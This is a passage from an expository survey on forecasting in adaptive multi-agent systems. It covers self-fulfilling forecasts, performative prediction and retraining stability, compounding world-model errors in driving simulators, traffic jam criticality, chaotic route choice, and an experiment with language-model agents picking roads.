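It is hard to avoid this problem by choosing the sellers' beliefs more carefully. Foster and Young illustrate this with an argument from the economist John Nachbar. Suppose each seller believes that its rival discounts front lights with some fixed but unknown probability, and considers every value from 0 to 1 possible. Each seller then updates its estimate and discounts whichever product looks more profitable, so it discounts front lights with certainty on some days and rear lights with certainty on others, depending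 on what has happened so far. Neither seller's beliefs allow for a rival that behaves this way. Adding such strategies to the beliefs changes the best replies, which may then fall outside the new beliefs too.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

If an overseer announces a forecast and people act on it, the announcement can make the forecast wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, argued that a forecaster can account for this reaction. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, recounts their argument and a similar one that Herbert Simon made about election polls in 1954. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows when the forecaster announces p. The forecast is correct if p = R(p), which makes p a fixed point of R.

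If the predicted quantity is a share between 0 and 1 and R is continuous, at least one fixed point exists. At p = 0 the outcome can't be below the forecast, and at p = 1 it can't be above it, so the two must be equal for some p from 0 to 1. Grunberg and Modigliani, like Simon, used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this result to several quantities at once.

Suppose a traffic service announces that a share p of drivers will take the main road instead of a side road. Some drivers avoid the main road when they expect it to be busy, so the actual share is, say, 0.9 − 0.8p. A forecast of 0.6 produces a share of 0.42, but a forecast of 0.5 produces a share of 0.5. If drivers responded more strongly, with a share of 1.1 − 1.2p, the correct forecast would still be 0.5.

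The two cases differ when the service doesn't know the formula and announces the last observed share each day. Starting from 0.6, the first formula gives 0.42, 0.564, 0.449 and 0.541, and the shares converge to 0.5 because each error is 0.8 times the previous one, with the opposite sign. The second gives 0.38, 0.644, 0.327 and 0.707, and the shares move further from 0.5 because each error is 1.2 times the previous one, again with the opposite sign. By the ninth day the formula gives a share below zero, which means nobody takes the main road. After that, everyone takes it one day and nobody the next.

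The service could prevent these swings by moving only halfway from its last forecast to the last observed share. Under the second formula, its forecasts would then be 0.6, 0.49, 0.501 and so on, converging quickly. The swings came from how the service revised its forecasts, so stopping them doesn't require any change in how drivers respond.

Palacio-Vera similarly models people who revise their own expectations. When everyone does the opposite of what they expect others to do, like these drivers, behaviour cycles endlessly if people fully correct each error, but can settle if they correct only part of it. A correct forecast of the eventual share can then come true even if people only partly believe it. The forecast may be wrong for the next day but right for a later one, so accuracy can rise with lead time, when it usually falls.

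### What the forecaster has to know

A forecaster can know that a correct forecast exists without knowing what it is. Palacio-Vera points out that finding it directly requires knowing R, including how far people will believe the announcement. Suppose 70% of drivers would take the main road without a forecast, and only half of all drivers pay attention to the service. If that half follows the first formula, the overall share taking the main road becomes 0.8 − 0.4p. The correct forecast is now about 0.57, and announcing 0.5 produces 0.6.

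A fixed point may also fail to exist. If every driver avoids the main road whenever the forecast is above 0.5 and takes it otherwise, any forecast above 0.5 produces a share of 0 and any other forecast produces a share of 1, so no forecast is correct. The continuity argument doesn't apply because the drivers' response jumps, as the best reply does in matching pennies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a related problem in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. A statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved.

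Some responses have many fixed points, meaning that many different forecasts would each come true if announced. Palacio-Vera's example is a bank run, in which depositors withdraw their money if they expect others to. A forecast of a run comes true if everyone believes it, and so does a forecast of no run. A public forecast can therefore be correct even when nobody could have made a correct private one, because announcing it determines the outcome.

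When the forecaster is unsure how agents will respond to a forecast, the most accurate forecast may be systematically wrong. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) studies forecasts that a policymaker reacts to. A forecaster who knows exactly how the policymaker will react can fully correct for the reaction and remain unbiased, but uncertainty about the reaction generally leads to a biased forecast.

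In the traffic service example, suppose the share is equally likely to be 0.9 − 0.2p or 0.9 − 1.4p, where p is the announced forecast. Announcing 0.5 gives a share of 0.8 or 0.2, so the forecast is right on average, with a mean squared error of 0.09. Announcing 0.45 gives 0.81 or 0.27, which average 0.54, so the forecast is too low on average, but its mean squared error is only 0.081. The error falls because drivers react less to a lower forecast, which makes the share less variable. An overseer therefore can't conclude that an agent is forecasting badly just because its forecasts are consistently too high or too low.

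### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative when it changes the outcome it is about. Perdomo and colleagues introduced a general framework for this in 2020. The usual measure of a model's error assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. The performative risk of a model f, as Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, define it, is instead

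PR(f) = E[ℓ(f, z)], with z drawn from D(f).

Here ℓ is the loss (the penalty for error), z is an outcome, and D(f) is the distribution of outcomes when f is in use.

Developers often deal with changing data by retraining, which means fitting the model again to the data that the last version produced. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the distribution of outcomes can move for a given change in the model. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum, and the smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes. For a forecast of a single number with squared error, γ/β is 1, so the condition requires that a change in the forecast move the average outcome by less than the change itself. The drivers' first formula has a sensitivity of 0.8 and meets the condition, but the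 second has a sensitivity of 1.2 and doesn't.

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but another model may have a lower performative risk. Suppose that when a forecaster announces a probability p of a bank run, the true probability becomes 0.2 + 0.6p. Retraining converges to the correct forecast of 0.5, which has an expected squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster announces 0 instead, the true probability is 0.2, and so is the expected squared error. Announcing 1 gives the same error. The accurate forecast has the highest error because it makes the outcome as uncertain as possible.

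Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, study an AI forecaster with this incentive. The remedy in their title, a stop-gradient, makes training ignore one of the ways a model's output affects its score, here the effect of the prediction on the outcome. In the bank example, each update would move the forecast towards the current chance of a run as if that chance were fixed, which leads to 0.5.

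Several predictors can be unstable together even if each would be stable alone. Suppose two navigation apps announce forecasts p₁ and p₂, and the share of drivers on the main road is 1.1 − 0.6p₁ − 0.6p₂. If one app keeps its forecast at 0.5 while the other retrains daily, the second app's forecasts converge because its sensitivity is 0.6. If both retrain daily on the last observed share, they make the same forecast from then on, and their errors grow because their combined sensitivity is 1.2. A developer who tested either app against a fixed version of the other would not detect this instability.

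If the apps retrained on alternate days, each using the latest share, their errors would shrink by about 40% every two days on average. So an overseer could also make the road more predictable by staggering the updates, without changing either app's forecasting method.

### How deeply to model an opponent

An agent can try to anticipate a rival's response instead of waiting to observe it. It might model what the rival will do, what the rival expects the agent to do, and so on. Trivedi and colleagues note that any practical test of an AI system against opponents who model it must stop this regress at some depth, which makes the choice of depth important.

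The choice matters more when the response is stronger. Suppose a forecaster expects the share of drivers taking the main road to be 0.6 if nobody thinks ahead. Under the first formula, drivers who anticipate 0.6 produce a share of 0.42, drivers who anticipate 0.42 produce 0.564, and the sequence continues exactly as in daily re-forecasting. At ten levels of reasoning the share is within about 0.01 of 0.5, so misjudging the depth by one level hardly affects the forecast. Under the second formula, each extra level moves the share further from 0.5.

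In the game between the two sellers, the levels never converge because the best replies cycle endlessly, as in matching pennies. Misjudging the opponent's depth by one level can make an otherwise correct forecast completely wrong. More computing power lets an agent consider more levels, but doesn't show where its opponent will stop.

### Forecasting responses from past data

Trivedi and colleagues argue that developers can't use past data to predict how a capable AI system will fare among people and programs that adapt to it. They reason that large-scale deployment creates situations with no precedent, that people may respond to the predictions themselves, and that there are too many possible combinations of behaviour to model. They also describe a "self-undermining" effect, in which a system that exploits regularities in past behaviour gives others a reason to abandon them. More training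 on old data could then make the system perform worse in use.

They prove that this effect occurs when the other agents respond as well as they can to the system, their responses vary smoothly with it, and their adaptation harms it enough to outweigh the direct benefit of a better system. The theorem doesn't show how often real agents adapt so strongly or in a harmful direction. It also doesn't show that the decline is unpredictable, since a forecaster who knew how the agents in the proof respond could calculate it in advance.

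In the traffic example, years of traffic counts from before the service existed contain no information about how drivers respond to its forecasts, but two days of announcements can be enough to estimate that response. If a forecast of 0.6 produces 0.42, and a forecast of 0.42 then produces 0.564, the slope is −0.8, assuming the response is a straight line and nothing else has changed. The service can then calculate that a forecast of 0.5 would produce 0.5. It doesn't need to model every driver, so the number of possible combinations of individual choices doesn't prevent it from making this particular forecast.

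The argument about novelty is therefore the strongest of the three for a first release, when there are no earlier responses to learn from. Trivedi and colleagues themselves describe the ways in which people, institutions and algorithms adapt as "uncertain in detail but predictable in kind". A developer could release a system in stages and measure the response each time. But a small trial may not show how people will respond once most of their competitors use the system, and their responses may keep changing as they learn. The developer can therefore forecast only as far ahead as people keep responding the way they did when measured.

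## An agent's own forecasts and how their errors compound

Even when other agents don't change their behavior, an agent's forecasts usually get worse with lead time because it builds each one on the last. An agent that plans often has a world model, which predicts the next state of its surroundings from the current state and a possible action. Developers train this model on records of past events. To look further ahead, the agent feeds each prediction back into the model, producing a simulated future called a rollout. It makes rollouts for several possible actions and chooses the action with the best result. If the pricing agent predicts its market one day at a time, its forecast for Sunday starts from its forecast for Saturday, which starts from its forecast for Friday.

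### Why errors compound

Let e(h) be the distance between the predicted state and the true one after h steps. At the next step, the model adds a new error of at most ε, even if it starts from the right state. But it starts from a state that is already wrong by e(h), and the real system can turn a difference of that size into one up to L times as large. Together these give

e(h+1) ≤ L·e(h) + ε.

If the agent knows the current state exactly, e(0) is 0. Applying the rule repeatedly gives ε after one step, ε + Lε after two, and in general

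e(h) ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(h−1)).

The right-hand side equals hε when L is 1, and ε(L^h − 1)/(L − 1) otherwise.

Suppose a self-driving car predicts another car's position step by step. Each step adds up to 0.1 m of new error and multiplies the existing error by at most L. After ten steps, the total error is at most 1.0 m if L = 1 and about 1.59 m if L = 1.1. If L = 0.9, it is at most about 0.65 m after ten steps and stays below 1 m however many steps the car predicts.

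L plays the same role as e^λ in the earlier formula for the forecast horizon, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. That formula assumed a perfect model and an imperfect starting state, but here the model's errors limit the horizon. With a tolerance of 2 m and L = 1, the forecast is guaranteed to stay within tolerance for 20 steps, and halving ε doubles this to 40. With L = 1.1, halving ε extends the guarantee only from 11 steps to 16.

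These are worst cases. If L = 1 and the ten errors point in random directions, they partly cancel and typically add up to about 0.3 m. But if the model always underestimates how hard drivers brake, its errors add up in full.

The formula can also be too optimistic, because ε may grow during the rollout. A model is most accurate in situations that resemble its training data. A rollout that has drifted may show a car straddling two lanes, which is rare in recorded driving data, so the model's next prediction is likely to be worse. Machine-learning researchers call this covariate shift.

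Shorter steps can make compounding errors worse by giving the model more chances to build on its own mistakes. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert et al., 2023) used one motion-prediction model to simulate eight seconds of traffic. The average error was 2.5 m when the model made a new prediction twice a second and 6.8 m when it did so ten times a second. Assuming that everyone keeps the same speed and direction gave an error of 7.9 m, which is not much worse.

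### Realistic traffic or the right path?

Waymo, a self-driving car company, runs the public challenge that Montali and colleagues describe. Each entry receives a map and 1.1 seconds of recorded movement, and must simulate the next eight seconds in 0.1-second steps. A scene contains up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The entry produces 32 rollouts of each scene and must continue from its own previous output at every step.

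The score measures how realistic the rollouts are as a group, because a recording shows only one possible outcome. Suppose a driver is equally likely to turn left before or after an oncoming bus, and the two choices lead to positions 20 m apart. The forecast with the lowest mean squared error places the car halfway between those positions, where it will never be. A realistic simulator shows each choice in half of its rollouts, but its mean squared error is twice as high, as with the realistic weather trajectories described earlier.

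Waymo's score uses nine measurements, including speed, distance to the nearest road user and collisions. For each one, it uses how often different values occur in the 32 rollouts to estimate the probability of the recorded value. Collisions and leaving the road count double. The timing within the eight seconds doesn't have to match, so braking a second later than the recorded driver lowers the score only slightly. For the same reason, even a copy of the recording scores less than 1.

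The most realistic entry in the 2023 competition had an average error of 3.9 m, while a less realistic one averaged only 2.1 m. In *RLFTSim*, Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) give a reason not to train simulators to stay close to the recording. Once a simulated car is in a different situation, returning abruptly to the recorded path may be wrong. When they rewarded a simulator for staying close, its realism didn't improve.

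Realism scores are now close to the practical maximum. In a comparison in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026), assuming constant velocity scores 0.399 and copying the recording scores 0.833. The best model there, from *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), scores 0.786, or 89% of the way from the first score to the second. Yet even the closest of its 32 rollouts is off by 1.3 m on average. Ahmadi and colleagues report a slightly higher score of 0.787 but caution that scores may be levelling off partly because of flaws in the measure.

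A model that simulates traffic realistically can still drive poorly. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest realism score collided more and completed fewer tasks than agents that had learned by driving among copies of themselves. The score can also penalise safe driving. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a case in which noisy data show the recorded car hitting the edge of the road, so rollouts that avoid the edge lose points. The paper reports such cases in about 6% of the scenes checked.

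### When other drivers react

In an open-loop test, the other road users follow a fixed record, while in a closed-loop test they react to what the simulated car does. Usage varies, however. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) calls a test closed-loop if the model receives new observations at each step. In many tests called closed-loop, the car's errors carry forward into later steps, but the traffic around it is replayed from a record and doesn't react.

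Forecasts that are accurate in open-loop tests can fail once others react to the agent. Suppose that in every recording, the driver stayed in lane and the car in the next lane kept its speed. A forecast that the other car will keep its speed is then perfect in open-loop tests. But if the agent starts to change lanes, the other driver may brake or accelerate, and these recordings contain no evidence of which is more likely.

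Yadav and Meisen (2026) point out in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* that an agent trained with replayed traffic may also learn to wait for a gap that is certain to appear in the recording instead of negotiating for one. Montali and colleagues add that replayed drivers seem too aggressive because they never give way, while simple rule-based drivers give way too easily.

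Simulated drivers that react realistically are hard to build. Yadav and Meisen trained one driving model among simulated road users that were supposed to respond to it, and another among replayed traffic. The model trained with responsive traffic had at least 23% fewer collisions in the first second of a test, but the one trained with replayed traffic did better after four seconds. Yadav and Meisen attribute the early advantage to learning how to negotiate. But Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026), in *Rectify, Don't Regret*, report the same overall collision rates for such a comparison and conclude that the supposedly reactive road users mostly reproduced their recorded paths. The simulator gave each road user a recorded future position to aim for, which left little reason to react. The early advantage is therefore weak evidence that reactive traffic helps.

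### Errors at different lead times

*A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections* (Ranjan, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) measures how forecast errors grow at a real intersection in Florida. The model was trained on 54 minutes of video and tested on the next six. Its average error was 0.83 m at two seconds, 1.28 m at five and 2.04 m at ten. The best of three baselines that assumed constant speed along the lane had errors of 0.96, 2.45 and 3.61 m at the same times. With a tolerance of 2 m, the model's horizon is just under ten seconds, while the baseline's is between two and five.

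The model's error was 14% lower than the baseline's at two seconds, 48% lower at five and 43% lower at ten. Both sets of errors would probably be higher for moving traffic alone, since many of the cars were waiting at a red light. The ten-second figures cover fewer cars, because a car had to stay in view for the whole period to count.

Ranjan and colleagues also trained a version on smoothed paths to remove jitter from the video tracking. This reduced the error at two seconds to 0.76 m but increased it at ten seconds to 2.45 m. They suggest that smoothing slightly distorts the current state, which matters more at longer lead times. A developer who compared the two versions only on short forecasts would have picked the one that was worse at long forecasts.

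An agent can avoid some compounding of errors by predicting a distant moment directly, without predicting the steps in between. *FlowSim* (Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a simulator that predicts a driving system's internal representation of a scene. The error was the distance between the path the system planned from this simulated representation and the path it planned from real sensor data. Predicting in half-second steps gave errors of 0.38, 0.49, 0.55 and 0.58 m over four steps. Predicting each moment directly gave 0.49 m at half a second and 0.52 m at two seconds. The direct method was less accurate at first but more accurate from 1.5 seconds onwards.

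The step-by-step errors closely match the recursion with L at about 0.55, which would make them level off near 0.62 m. Four figures are too few to establish this, though. L is probably so low because the simulator received the recorded positions of the surrounding cars at every step, which an agent forecasting an unknown future would not have. These errors also measure disagreement between two plans, so they don't show how far either plan was from the path the car took.

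A second experiment by Wu and colleagues shows how a small initial difference can grow. They removed the information that linked each car to its position in the previous step from another driving system. This increased the error from 0.48 to 0.61 m at half a second, and from 0.77 to 1.97 m at four seconds.

### Looking again and replanning

An agent rarely has to carry out a whole plan without observing again. It can plan six seconds ahead, carry out the first half second, observe the result and replan. In the example with L = 1.1, if each step takes a tenth of a second and the agent observes every half second, its error reaches at most 0.61 m before a new observation corrects it. The agent can therefore manage with a forecast horizon much shorter than its plan.

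An agent that replans often still needs to forecast far enough ahead to avoid mistakes it can't undo. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared takes 3.3 seconds and 33 metres to stop. The agent driving it must predict at least 3.3 seconds in advance whether a crossing will be clear, however often it checks. A pricing agent can reverse a price cut within the hour, but if it orders lights that take six weeks to arrive, it has to forecast demand six weeks ahead.

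Replanning more often can also make an agent less safe. Yadav and Meisen trained two models on recorded driving, and also trained one of them to continue from positions its own driving had led to. Each model then drove for six seconds in replayed traffic. The table shows how often they collided on nuScenes, a standard driving dataset, and at a busy intersection in Frankfurt.

| Time between plans | nuScenes, recordings only | nuScenes, with practice | Frankfurt, recordings only | Frankfurt, with practice |
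|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 2.98% | 2.91% | 1.43% | 1.31% |
| 3 s | 2.69% | 2.49% | 2.07% | 1.31% |
| 2 s | 2.49% | 2.18% | 3.19% | 1.33% |
| 1 s | 2.74% | 2.00% | 10.13% | 2.08% |
| 0.5 s | 3.95% | 3.10% | 14.04% | 5.81% |

On nuScenes, replanning every two seconds was safer than following one plan for six seconds because the car had more recent information. But each new plan starts from wherever the car's earlier mistakes have put it. Although the car observes that position correctly, a model trained only on recordings has few examples in its training data of how to recover from it. Practice reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. The crash rates in these tests aren't realistic, since the replayed drivers never brake to avoid a collision.

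Yadav and colleagues found that the benefit of practice took time to appear. When the cars replanned every half second on nuScenes, both models had the same collision rate for the first 1.5 seconds, but by six seconds their rates differed by 1.7 percentage points.

They also found that one common training method tied a model to a particular replanning interval. The method let the model adjust its earlier predictions to make the later ones easier, and the model had its lowest collision rate at the interval used in training. An overseer who approves an agent at one interval should therefore test it again before allowing a different interval.

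### World models with several agents

A world model for a shared environment has to predict what the other agents will do. Rahmani and colleagues distinguish centralised simulators, in which one model predicts every agent's next state, from decentralised ones, in which each agent has its own decision rule. A centralised model can keep the agents' movements consistent, but Yadav and Meisen warn that models that forecast all agents jointly assume idealised cooperation. If a joint forecast includes both the agent's lane change and another driver making room for it, the agent may rely on room that the other driver never intended to make.

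Waymo's rules require separate models for the self-driving car and the surrounding traffic. Each model receives what has happened so far but not the other's next move, so a developer can test a different driving program with the same traffic model.

Some multi-agent models can run for a long time without breaking down. Ranjan and colleagues trained one version of their model on data from SUMO, a widely used rule-based traffic simulator, and let it control every car at a simulated intersection for 4,000 seconds (40,000 steps). The average travel time was 28.8 seconds, compared with 28.2 in SUMO, but cars came within a second of colliding 366 times, compared with 32. With a version that received no information about where the car in front ended, cars ran 199 red lights, compared with 5 with the full model, yet travel times were also close to SUMO's.

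In the 4,000-second run, only about seven cars were present at a time, and each stayed for about 28 seconds on average, so most errors disappeared when the car left. The run therefore doesn't show that the model can forecast one car for 4,000 seconds. Errors may last much longer in a market, where the same sellers stay for years.

A world model's predictions about actions nobody took are also difficult to check. Wu and colleagues changed a recorded scene so that the car in front drove on instead of stopping at a red light. Their simulator produced a plausible 5.5-second continuation, but no recording exists to show whether it was right.

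### How language-model agents lose track

Agents built on language models often have no separate world model and instead track their surroundings through the text of their past observations and actions. Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, studied how accurately agents do this in tasks such as puzzles, customer service and household chores in a simulated home. At each step, the researchers worked out from the log what the agent's behaviour implied about the state of the task, and compared this with the true state.

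If errors were independent, a 1% chance of error at each step would give a 47% chance of at least one error in 64 steps. Song and Cai found that errors cluster instead. At the same average error rate, more runs then have no errors, but the runs that do go wrong stay wrong for longer. An overseer who knows only the average error rate could therefore underestimate how long an agent will keep making errors once it starts.

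The errors didn't grow without limit, but this is weak evidence that such agents are predictable, because each task had a limited number of steps and possible states. In the household tasks, agents often recovered from mistaken beliefs. None of the tasks included rivals that learned from the agent's behaviour, and such rivals could make its beliefs go out of date faster.

Song and Cai also found that agents can keep taking valid actions after losing track of the task. They scored each action 1 if it was valid and 0 if not, then subtracted the accuracy of the agent's picture of the task, where 1 is perfect. In a set of general research questions, the gap reached 0.857 when agents drew intermediate conclusions, so their picture was at most about 14% accurate on average. Similarly, a customer-service agent that wrongly believes it has cancelled an order could issue a refund and the system would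 accept it, so an overseer who checks only for rejected actions would miss the error.

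## Traffic flow and route choice near capacity

A self-driving car needs to predict what nearby road users will do over the next few seconds, but road network managers want warning of jams at least half an hour in advance. Predicting jams that early is hard partly because they can form without an accident, roadworks or any other visible cause.

### How one slowdown becomes a jam

The Nagel-Schreckenberg model, which two physicists published in 1992, reproduces such jams with very simple drivers. It divides a single-lane road into cells that each hold one car or none. A car's speed is the number of cells it moves per step, usually up to 5. At every step, all drivers apply four rules at once:

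1. Accelerate: raise the speed by 1, up to the maximum.
2. Brake: if the speed exceeds the number of empty cells ahead, reduce it to that number.
3. Slow down at random: with a fixed probability, reduce the speed by 1 more, but not below 0.
4. Move forward by that many cells.

Suppose a line of cars travels at speed 5 with five empty cells between each car and the next. If the first driver slows to 4 for one step, the gap behind shrinks to four cells. The second driver then has to brake to 4, which shrinks the gap in front of the third, and so on. If nobody else slowed at random, this slowdown would pass back along the line unchanged. But any driver who brakes to 4 may also slow at random to 3, which forces the next driver down to 3 or less. After enough of these random slowdowns, a car far back in the line stops. It then needs at least five steps to regain full speed, while the cars behind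 it keep arriving.

With ten empty cells between cars, the same slowdown shrinks one gap to nine cells and no driver behind has to brake. Traffic density, measured in cars per cell, therefore determines how far a disturbance spreads.

In *Emergent Traffic Jams*, Nagel and Paczuski tested whether the effect of a small disturbance grows or fades. They used a version of the model in which cars travelling freely at full speed never slow at random. They stopped one car in smooth traffic and timed how long the resulting jam lasted, repeating this more than 60,000 times. How long jams can last depends on whether the traffic density is below, at or above a critical value.

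Below the critical density, jams have a typical maximum lifetime, which quadruples each time the gap between the actual and critical density halves. Above the critical density, some jams never clear. At the critical density, jams have no typical lifetime. The chance that a jam lasts longer than t steps falls as 1/√t, so about one in ten of the jams that last 100 steps will last 10,000, and about one in a hundred will last a million.

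The reason is easiest to see when the maximum speed is 1. A jam grows when a car joins at the back and shrinks when one leaves at the front. At the critical density, cars join and leave equally often, so the jam's length changes at random, like the price described earlier, and the jam ends when its length reaches zero. An overseer who saw a car stop could therefore give the odds that the jam will last an hour, but could not predict whether it will.

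The critical density is also where the road carries the most traffic. A road can't sustain a higher flow than the rate at which cars leave a jam, because any jam that formed would then keep growing.

### Does efficiency always cost predictability?

In *Traffic at the Edge of Chaos* (1995), Nagel and Rasmussen simulated traffic with a very simple model of how people drive. They found that travel times become sharply less predictable when flow reaches its maximum. Traffic management tends to bring more of the road network to maximum flow, so they argued that it would make the whole system much harder to predict, and they supported this with a simulation of a simplified network.

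Later theory supports part of this argument. In *Self-Organized Criticality of Traffic Flow*, Laval (2023) studied a simpler model in which cars move one cell at a time and never slow at random, so only their starting positions are uncertain. Near the critical density, jam sizes vary so widely that their average does not converge as more jams are measured. Laval recommends keeping traffic well below this density. In *Evidence of Non-Equilibrium Critical Phenomena in a Simple Model of Traffic*, Jha, Wiesenfeld and colleagues (2025) found that the time this model takes to settle rises sharply as the density approaches the critical value from either side.

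But Laval shows that total delay and average speed don't vary so extremely. A traffic manager could therefore forecast the total delay on a road reasonably well without being able to forecast the size of the next jam.

The strictly critical behaviour also depends on the unrealistic assumption that drivers at full speed never slow at random, as they sometimes do in the original model. *Life-Times of Simulated Traffic Jams* reports that jam lifetimes in that model follow the critical pattern only over a limited range, after which very long jams become rarer than the pattern predicts. Cutting the random slowdowns at full speed by a factor of 100 extended the range from about one and a half powers of ten to three. Nagel and Paczuski warn that cruise control and automatic car-following could make large jams more likely by removing small fluctuations and moving traffic closer to its critical point.

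Drivers can also bring a road network to capacity without a central manager. Rieser and Nagel, in *Network breakdown “at the edge of chaos” in multi-agent traffic simulations*, simulated more than 260,000 commuters around Zurich. Each day, some of them tried a new route or departure time, and most of the others repeated the plan that had worked best. Traffic flowed smoothly on most days, but on day 241 a jam began in the city centre at 7:35 and spread until most of the network had stopped. The next day, many drivers went north to avoid the centre and caused another breakdown in the north.

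Rieser and Nagel suggest that drivers had filled the spare capacity on so many roads that the network could no longer absorb a slightly longer queue. Breakdowns came in runs of several days, so an overseer who had seen one could expect more. The first breakdown in a run was much harder to anticipate, because similar small jams also formed on calm days and cleared. Rieser and Nagel had no data on whether real cities behave this way.

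*Slower but Faster* (Dailisan, Akbarzadeh and Helbing, 2026) compared roundabouts with four kinds of traffic signal in a simulated network of 16 intersections. On a regular grid, roundabouts produced the shortest delays at every level of demand. The standard deviation of trip times was about a third of the average under every method, so the method with the fastest trips also had the most predictable ones.

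On an irregular grid, this held only up to about twice the normal demand. At about three times, the roundabouts gridlocked. As the network approached gridlock, the variance of trip times grew much faster than the average. Even when roundabouts and the best signals gave the same average trip time, trips through the roundabouts were less predictable. Signals that responded to local queues kept the standard deviation of trip times below half the average at every load.

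Nagel and Rasmussen's claim is therefore too broad. A better junction design can make trips faster and more predictable if demand stays the same. Trips become less predictable when managers or drivers use the improvement to fill the remaining capacity. Some forecasts remain possible even then. In Dailisan and colleagues' simulations, the irregular network broke down when average demand reached about 3.1 times the normal level, whether demand was nearly steady or came in large surges.

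### Drivers who learn from yesterday

Drivers' reactions to congestion can make traffic unpredictable from one day to the next, even if nothing random happens on the road. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games*, modelled a large population that chooses between two roads every morning. The travel time on each road is proportional to the number of drivers on it. Drivers learn by multiplicative weights, the standard rule described earlier, so a slow trip makes them less likely to choose the same road again. If a share x takes the first road today, tomorrow's share is

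x′ = x / (x + (1 − x)e^(a(x − b))).

Here b is the equilibrium share, at which both roads take equally long. The number a is proportional to both total demand and the strength of drivers' reactions. When x is above b, the first road is slower and its share falls the next day.

Near the equilibrium, the share's distance from b changes by a factor of 1 − a·b(1 − b) each day. The distance shrinks only if a·b(1 − b) is below 2, so if b is 0.7, a must be below 2/0.21, or about 9.5. With a = 9, the factor is −0.89, and the share overshoots b by a little less each day until it settles. With a = 10, the factor is −1.1, and the swings grow at first. Starting from 60%, the share goes to 80.3%, 59.3%, 81.0% and 58.7%, and eventually alternates between about 57% and 83%.

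An overseer can easily forecast such an alternation. But when a reaches about 12.9, the alternation also becomes unstable, and a four-day cycle replaces it. As demand rises further, the cycle's length keeps doubling until the share moves chaotically. With a = 20, a small error in the measured share more than triples each day when traffic is near equilibrium, though it can shrink on days when nearly everyone takes the same road.

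Chotibut and colleagues proved that chaos appears at high enough demand for every value of b except 0.5. When the two roads are identical (b = 0.5), drivers alternate between them once a exceeds 8. At very high demand, almost everyone takes one road one day and the other road the next, which nearly doubles the average travel time but makes traffic very easy to forecast.

The long-run average share remains predictable throughout. The rule implies that

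ln(x′/(1 − x′)) = ln(x/(1 − x)) − a(x − b).

Adding this up over T days shows that a times the sum of the daily gaps x − b equals the first value of ln(x/(1 − x)) minus the last. Those values stay within fixed limits, so the average gap shrinks in proportion to 1/T. With b = 0.7 and a = 20, the daily share can be anywhere from about 11% to nearly 100%, but once it is within that range, its average over any 30 days is within two percentage points of 70%.

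Average travel time doesn't return to its equilibrium value in the same way, because crowded days slow more people than empty days help. It exceeds the equilibrium value by a fraction equal to the variance of x divided by b(1 − b), which is about 8% for the alternation between 57% and 83%. An overseer would need to know both the average share and how much it varies to forecast average travel time.

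Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021), in *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games*, proved similar results, including the one about averages, for a wider family of learning rules. They also found a case where a stable equilibrium and chaos exist in the same game. Drivers settle at the equilibrium if they start near it, but may never do so if they start elsewhere. An overseer who slightly perturbed settled traffic would see it recover and find no sign of the chaos.

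Variety among drivers doesn't necessarily make traffic easier to predict. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) cites work in which complex behaviour persists even when drivers learn at different rates or adjust their rates over time. Forgetting can help, as it did in the games with random payoffs. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022) finds that memory loss can prevent chaos.

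### When software chooses the route

Drivers who use the same navigation software may react more uniformly than drivers who decide for themselves. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested an extreme case in which all 50 drivers were copies of one GPT model. In each of 60 rounds, every agent chose one of two identical roads. A road took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of agents on it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. All agents knew their own recent travel times, and some groups also received a daily message.

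| Daily message | Agents changing road each day | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96 min |
| Yesterday's travel times | 66% | 71 min |
| Name of the less crowded road | about 70% | 64 min |
| The same tip, with a warning that others may follow it | 7% | 95 min |

The slowest groups were the easiest to forecast. Without a message, nearly all the agents switched roads together, so predicting the opposite of today's traffic was almost always right. With the warning, about 96% stayed on one road, so predicting no change was almost always right. In the runs that Ezaki and colleagues extended, this crowding lasted for 100 rounds, even though an agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents who received only the tip were harder to predict individually, but travel times on their roads typically differed from the 60-minute ideal by only about ten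 minutes.

Changing the message could overturn these patterns. When agents saw yesterday's travel times instead of the warning, 96% to 100% of them chose the emptier road the next day and congested it instead. A forecast based only on past traffic would have predicted congestion on the wrong road.

Data from people would also have been misleading, because twelve groups of 20 people stayed close to an even split whether they received yesterday's travel times or the tip with the warning. In groups that mixed people with agents, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. Two other language models reacted to the warning in the same direction as the GPT model but didn't lock onto one road. A developer would therefore have to measure each model's response and repeat the measurement as the share of automated drivers changes.

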